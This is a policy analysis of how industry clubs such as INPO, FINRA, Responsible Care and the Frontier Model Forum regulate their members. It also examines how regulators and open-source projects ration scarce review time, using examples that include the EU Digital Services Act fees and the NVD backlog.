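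INPO's inspections are demanding. INPO visits each plant about every two years, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, prepared with INPO. A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 experts, who among other things watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies. Visits between full reviews use smaller teams. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and reports the results to the company's chief executive. Between visits, its staff follow each plant's data and give weaker plants more attention. The NRC's chair told Camacho that this process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

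Chief executives must also meet with one another to discuss the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one power company said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but knew less about his coal plants.

Unplanned shutdowns have become much less frequent, according to INPO's part of the national report. Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine because every plant joined, which leaves no outsiders for comparison, and operators gained experience over the same years.

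INPO can also turn to the regulator. INPO has no legal authority over the companies, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted, but it has twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

Even so, INPO can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it. The following year, INPO began special visits to check other members' plants for this kind of corrosion.

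New companies may not feel they share the same stake. Nine companies are taking part in a government pilot programme for new reactor designs, and Camacho found that only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo, another of the nine, said it was "too early" to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

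### Brokers who have to join

The law requires nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so FINRA doesn't have to persuade firms to join. It has about 3,300 member firms with more than 600,000 brokers, and their fees pay for most of its work. FINRA sets exams, inspects firms, and can fine or expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals.

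FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so outsiders can check how well it oversees them. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry. This suggests that FINRA let too many repeat offenders continue, though customers could have looked them up in the same records.

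Compulsory membership makes expulsion a severe penalty, because an expelled firm can't stay in business. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body with similar power over AI companies would probably also need a public agency to review its decisions, and that review would take time.

### Chemical companies without inspectors

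The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Thousands of people had died after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe an industry association's programme of ten principles, six codes and more than 100 management practices. The association required every member to take part, but companies assessed their own progress and no outsider had to check it. The codes did not set target levels for emissions, and a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the rules.

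King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using a government register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a relatively harmless alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and type of business:

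relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

Companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That second test can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence that the programme did no harm. Neither test found that members improved faster.

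The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement. King and Lenox could tell that non-members had done at least as well only because the law required both groups to report their emissions. They also suggest the programme may have increased public pressure on non-members.

King and Lenox describe an industry's reputation as a commons. Any company's accident can damage it, and when it improves, no company in the industry can be excluded from the benefit. But unlike a fish stock, a reputation depends on what people believe, so a trade association can protect it by changing those beliefs, without reducing pollution.

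By 2002, the industry had replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to a spokesman in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### What AI companies share with one another

The closest thing to an industry club in advanced AI is the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named its six members in testimony to Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describe:

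- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a company's systems;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone to make a biological weapon.

The Forum reports that members have shared all three, including collections of jailbreaks. It gives no count of reports or repairs, so outsiders can't tell whether members share most of what they find or very little. According to *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, the full agreement is not public, so readers can't find out whether or how the Forum enforces it.

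Members may also warn governments. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says that a developer may informally tell an agency about a new capability or early test results, depending on what both sides agree is useful. The Forum distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which a company typically has to inform an authority within a set time. Voluntary sharing can start before anyone has been harmed, but the company decides what to leave out.

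The Forum therefore resembles INPO's system for spreading lessons more than its inspections, because none of the three categories involves one member sending experts to examine another. Members also compete much harder than the electricity companies did. If a company's model has a dangerous flaw, a rival may gain its customers, whereas nuclear plants gained little from an accident at another plant.

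### Private inspectors for AI

Another approach, proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is for governments to license private regulators. Governments would set the results these regulators must achieve and require AI companies to hire one. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a public agency and update their tests more quickly.

A company that chooses its own inspector has a reason to choose a lenient one. If one of five licensed inspectors passes nearly everything, the other four can't maintain the standard by being strict. The government could assign inspectors to companies, or it could regularly recheck a sample of the inspectors' work and withdraw licences from those that miss too much. Both remedies require a public agency with enough skill to judge the inspectors.

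Legislators in California have considered several versions of outside checking:

| Bill | What it proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Yearly independent audits for developers of the largest models | The governor vetoed it |
| SB 813 (2025) | Private bodies, approved by the state, would certify models, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits | It stalled in committee in 2025 |
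| SB 53 (2025) | An earlier version required independent audits from 2030 | It became law without the audits |

SB 813 offered companies a strong reason to join, because people harmed by an approved model would find it harder to win compensation, even if an inspector had approved it wrongly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to a state office.

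### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and remains open to other signatories. A list published the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI.

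Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed Macron's Paris Call, but the other three members of the Frontier Model Forum are on neither list. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States and China did not sign.

The signatories agree to build a common framework for testing advanced models and to publish the "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to set up ways to shut them down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

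Some of the most important promises give companies a lot of discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text doesn't specify who decides when that applies. On serious incidents, signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing information and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties and names no body to check whether signatories keep their word. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

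A company that signs and then does nothing would therefore lose little unless journalists or governments noticed. Publishing results in a standard format, as signatories promise to do, could help them notice, much as the register of toxic emissions helped King and Lenox. But companies might label their most worrying results as sensitive.

### What stays inside the club

| | Who checks members | Strongest penalty | What the public can see |
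|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Visiting experts | Pressure from other members and insurers, or a report to the NRC | Little about individual evaluations |
| FINRA | Its own examiners | Expulsion from the business | Disciplinary records |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members themselves | Expulsion, never used | Emissions, through a government register |
| Frontier Model Forum | No inspectors announced | None announced | The kinds of information members share |
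| Paris Call | Nobody named | None | Non-sensitive test results, if signatories publish them |

There is a good argument for keeping some reports private. A plant manager who expects an INPO evaluation to be published may tell the inspectors less. AI companies may likewise discuss a failed safety test more openly with other developers if customers and investors won't immediately hear about it. Publishing some details could also help attackers.

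But the secrecy that lets members be open with each other also hides the club's mistakes. If all six members of the Forum use a similar safety test, and it misses the same dangerous behaviour in all their models, each may reassure the others. An outsider with a different test would be more likely to notice the behaviour, but would first have to know there was something to look for. Publication would also embarrass every member, so none has much reason to propose it.

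A club's secrecy also keeps useful warnings from other developers, since a jailbreak that works on several members' models may work on a start-up's model too. Once members have a fix, they have little reason other than competition to keep the warning to themselves.

Strict rules can exclude rivals as well. If an inspection costs $2 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.02% of it, while one with $10 million pays 20%. Established companies may sincerely believe that everybody needs the inspection, and still benefit when small competitors can't afford it. Charging fees that rise with revenue and inspecting less risky systems more lightly would reduce this effect.

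### When self-regulation is likely to work

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who studied Responsible Care, later described what effective programmes share in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. Pressure from outside the industry disciplines members, impartial people check compliance, and members can revise the rules. INPO and FINRA come much closer to this description than Responsible Care did in the 1990s.

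AI companies have the expertise to oversee themselves as a club, and they can act faster than a legislature. They lack an inspector with the right to enter their premises and a penalty that members would fear. Adding a penalty may be difficult without government help. King and Lenox explain that competition law often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement, because they could use the same power to shut out a rival. A public regulator can avoid this problem by imposing the penalty itself after the club's inspectors report a breach.

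Membership would probably also have to be compulsory for developers of the most dangerous models. INPO recruited every nuclear utility because each had expensive plants to lose, but a new AI company may have little to lose and could gain a lot by launching first. A law could require these developers to accept inspection but let them choose whether to join a club for sharing advice.

The public also needs figures to compare members with non-members. For AI, these could include the number of serious incidents, repair times, and results from a common set of tests. Every large developer would have to report them, whether or not it belonged to a club. With the register of toxic emissions, people who did not know how to run a chemical plant could still see that Responsible Care's members were improving no faster than other companies.

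## How can scarce oversight attention be rationed?

Regulators, courts and industry clubs all have fewer hours for reviewing than people could use. An office that adopts no rule for sharing those hours will probably default to answering whoever writes first or complains loudest. Economists call any way of deciding who gets something scarce "rationing", so this default counts, as does charging a price.

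### Six rules for sharing reviewers' time

| Rule | Protects | Excludes | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Equal treatment | People who can't afford to wait | File early and often |
| Most severe first | People facing the worst harm | Minor cases, perhaps for ever | Exaggerate |
| A quota per person | Everyone else, when one person files hundreds | Charities and researchers with many valid cases | Open more accounts |
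| Trusted reporters first | Reviewers, from poor reports | Newcomers | Earn trust with easy reports, then lend out the account |
| A charge | People already waiting | People without money | Pack several complaints into one |
| A limit on the system's decisions | People the system judges | People waiting for a decision | Claim that fewer decisions need review |

First come, first served works badly when filing takes no effort. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes an estimate that a popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once. If someone's AI agent files 400 appeals on Monday with an office that handles 200 a month, a person who files on Tuesday waits two months.

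A quota on reports would keep them from overwhelming reviewers. Banning reports written with AI would too, but *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026) argues that most of these reports are now quite good. A ban would therefore shut out many valid reports, and people could get around it by not saying they used AI.

Putting severe cases first can leave minor ones waiting indefinitely. If the office can hear 200 appeals a month and 200 severe ones always arrive, it never reaches the minor ones. It could reserve 20 places for minor cases chosen at random, which would also show whether staff were misjudging severity.

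Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators approve "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in illegal content, and platforms must deal with their notices first. This saves time if their notices are usually right, but a first-time reporter with an urgent warning has to wait behind them.

An office can also close for a while. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript software projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026 so people could rest. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency came up. A longer pause, or an emergency during this one, could have delayed an urgent repair.

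The last rule in the table limits the number of decisions an agency can make to what its reviewers can handle. An agency with 2,000 reviewer hours a month, whose decisions need a ten-hour review 5% of the time, could make at most 2,000 ÷ (0.05 × 10), or 4,000 decisions a month. To make 10,000, it would need either 5,000 hours of review or a better system. If only 2% of decisions needed review, the existing 2,000 hours would be enough. The agency therefore has a reason to improve its system, but also a reason to claim improvements it hasn't made, so someone else should check the 2% figure.

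### A charge equal to the delay

A congestion charge makes each person pay for the delay they impose on others. For the reviewer who can finish ten cases a day and receives 9.5, one more case adds a combined 38 days to other people's waits. If a day's delay costs the average person €5, the harm to others is €190. If the reviewer receives eight cases a day, the harm is €10.

A charge of €190 would be too high, though, because it would deter some people, and each case causes less delay when the queue is shorter. Suppose a charge of €45 reduces arrivals to nine a day. One more case then delays others by a combined nine days, a harm of €45, which equals the charge. The average time to a decision falls from two days to one.

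Charging a fee is efficient only if people's willingness to pay reflects how much their cases matter. A claimant whose benefits have stopped may be unable to pay €45 for an appeal worth €3,000, while a company can easily afford it for a trivial objection. An office that keeps the fees also has less reason to shorten its queue.

The office can deal with part of the problem by requiring a deposit and returning it if the complaint is valid. Someone who is 90% sure of being right expects to lose €4.50 of a €45 deposit, while someone guessing with a 5% chance of success expects to lose almost €43. But people still need the money up front, and reviewers sometimes reject valid complaints. According to LeadDev, Stenberg resisted when asked about requiring a deposit from people who report vulnerabilities in curl.

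### Who should pay?

Charging complainants reduces complaints but leaves the system just as faulty. The organisation that runs the system can prevent complaints by repairing it. If one fault causes 20 successful appeals a month and the organisation pays €500 for each, the fault costs it €10,000 a month until it repairs the system.

The operator should pay only for complaints that succeed, because otherwise a competitor could run up the operator's bill with false ones. The operator would still have a reason to hide the complaint form or refuse to admit mistakes, so an independent body should receive and decide the complaints. When the operator is a public agency, the money comes from taxpayers, but the agency's managers may still care about losing part of their budget.

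The Digital Services Act already imposes a levy on operators, though not by the case. The European Commission recovers the cost of supervising the largest platforms and search engines through an annual fee based on each service's average monthly users, as SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) explains. Article 43, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, caps the fee at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income in the previous year, so a company that earned €1 billion pays at most €500,000. If OpenAI makes a loss, it will owe nothing for ChatGPT, now one of the supervised services, however much work the chatbot creates for the Commission.

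The tasks that the fee covers cost €42.56 million in 2025 and took the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). That was fewer than six people for each of the 24 services supervised at the end of that year. The Commission had charged the companies €58.2 million in advance, Euronews reported, which was about €15.6 million more than it spent. It underspent partly because it recruited new staff later than planned, and a levy adds to oversight capacity only once the regulator has hired people.

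Dividing the bill has also led to lawsuits. The EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) describes how the Commission relied in particular on two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, to estimate user numbers. In September 2025, the court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. TechCentral.ie reports that the Commission got 12 months to redo the decisions and said the companies still had to pay for 2023.

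The supervisory fee pays for capacity but does little to reduce demand. A platform that wrongly removes another million posts pays the same as before, unless it gains or loses users. But the fee doesn't rise with complaints, so it gives the platform no reason to suppress them. A regulator could combine the two approaches by funding its permanent staff with a fee like this one and adding a smaller charge for each platform decision that an independent body overturns.

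### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

Companies that create work for reviewers can also do some of the checking themselves. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft tried this in a 2026 pilot that used AI to search for vulnerabilities. The pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

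A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes how a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour. At 45 minutes each, the maintainers would have needed 2,250 hours to read 3,000 raw findings, but only about 74 to read 99 reports. The seven researchers spent at most two days each on every project, which comes to 84 working days, or about seven hours per report.

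By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in an official release. The pilot saved a lot of reading, but repairs and releases still took time. A maintainer of Netty, another of the projects, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time.

These numbers don't show how many real vulnerabilities the checkers threw out. The six projects also came from a list that GitHub already funds, so the service was a club good. These projects are well known, and a Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI submissions hit large projects hardest (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Thousands of smaller projects would still have to do their own checking.

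### The National Vulnerability Database

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had to ration its analysts' work on a much larger scale. It runs the National Vulnerability Database, a free database of publicly known vulnerabilities. The analysts "enrich" each entry, for example by adding a severity score and a list of affected products, so that organisations can decide what to repair first.

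Enrichment almost stopped in February 2024, when a contract for the analysts lapsed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that the backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST had promised to clear it by the end of September 2024. To do that, NIST would have had to process about 6,200 entries a month, but it never processed more than 5,000.

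Lost funding and poor management contributed to the backlog, along with the growing number of vulnerabilities. A partner agency had supplied nearly $3.8 million in 2023, about half of the database's funding, and did not renew it the following year. NIST also had no strategic plan, gave analysts other tasks, and at least 21,000 times repeated work that the partner agency had already done. Better management could have helped considerably, but the inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team working only on enrichment would have processed just 5,300 entries a month.

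Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer try to enrich everything. It now gives priority to three groups, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists:

- vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used;
- vulnerabilities in software that the US federal government uses;
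- vulnerabilities in critical software, such as operating systems and web browsers.

NIST aims to enrich vulnerabilities known to be exploited within one business day, according to ITPro. In the period the inspector general examined, 34% of them had taken longer. Other new entries stay in the database without enrichment, and NIST moved the old backlog into an unscheduled category. Users can request enrichment of a particular entry by email, but this helps only those who know they can ask.

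These criteria are better than ranking everything by severity, because they depend mostly on facts that others can check. When the inspector general had pairs of specialists score 69 vulnerabilities, the two specialists gave identical ratings in only 12% of cases. That was a strict test, since each rating combines eight judgements. If two people agreed on each judgement 77% of the time, independently of the others, they would match on all eight about 12% of the time. But a ranking based on such scores would depend partly on who did the scoring.

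The criteria work less well for, say, a foreign hospital that uses specialised software. Skipping an entry can also create more work than it saves, as with the AI evaluations that users had to check for themselves. It therefore makes sense to prioritise widely used software.

NIST will probably have to leave far more vulnerabilities unenriched than it expected. The inspector general projected in May that there would be more than 60,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, but the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). The most NIST has ever enriched in a year is nearly 42,000. In August, it asked the public how to automate more of the work (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

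### Ostrom's design principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom identified eight design principles that tended to be present where communities had shared a scarce resource for generations without a market price or orders from the state. They could apply to an appeals office like this:

| Principle | At the appeals office |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may appeal, and about what |
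| Rules that suit local conditions and match use to contributions | Departments whose systems cause more appeals pay for more reviewers |
| Users help to change the rules | Claimants' groups have a say in which cases go first |
| Monitoring by users or people accountable to them | Those groups can see the backlog and check a sample of decisions |
| Graduated sanctions | People who file false appeals get a warning, then a lower quota, then a suspension |
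| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | People can challenge a suspension without a lawyer |
| The right to organise | The government accepts the rules that users and staff agree on |
| Nested layers | Local offices review cases, and a national body handles shared faults |

Ostrom's evidence came from irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures. In the Swiss village of Törbel, under a 1517 rule, nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. In a 2010 review of 91 studies, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás found the principles well supported. But communities didn't adopt these rules at random, so trust or stable membership could explain part of their success.

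*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that the principles also suit the resources behind AI, including data, computing power, models and evaluations. A dataset, like free evaluation software, is easy to copy but takes scarce work to maintain, and communities could govern that work instead of leaving it to companies or the state. The argument about upkeep is convincing and also applies to reviewers' time. But Garrido-Merchán uses "commons" for any resources that a community governs collectively, even if it is easy to exclude people from using them, so calling something a commons in this sense doesn't show that it faces the same problems as a fishery.

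### Where the principles fit, and where they strain

Clear boundaries suit an office with a known group of claimants. They are much harder to draw on the open internet, where one person can have 50 accounts and many users are machines. AI agents started more than 40% of the proposed code changes on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). An overseer who ignores strangers may also miss the only person who has noticed a serious fault, whereas villagers lose no fish by keeping strangers out of their fishery.

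Monitoring reporters is easy in one respect, because every report leaves a record and an office can work out how often each reporter is right. But somebody has to read the reports, which uses up the attention that the rules are meant to save. Monitoring a fishery doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use up fish. Checking only a random sample of each reporter's work would limit the attention used.

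The Digital Services Act already has graduated sanctions for people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices. Platforms must warn them, then stop processing their notices for a while. This works only if people can't easily return under another name. An office could limit new accounts to one report a month and raise the quota as reports prove valid, so that a new account is of little use. Someone could still get around the quota by using software to open many accounts. Requiring proof of identity would stop more people from doing this, but it would also deter whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous.

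The principles fit operators much better than complainants. The largest operators are few, well known and unable to disappear quickly, so a regulator can identify them, inspect their records and raise penalties step by step. Törbel's rule, which ties each person's use of the pasture to what that person provides, also suits them. Applied to AI, it would let an operator make only as many decisions as it had paid for reviewers to check.
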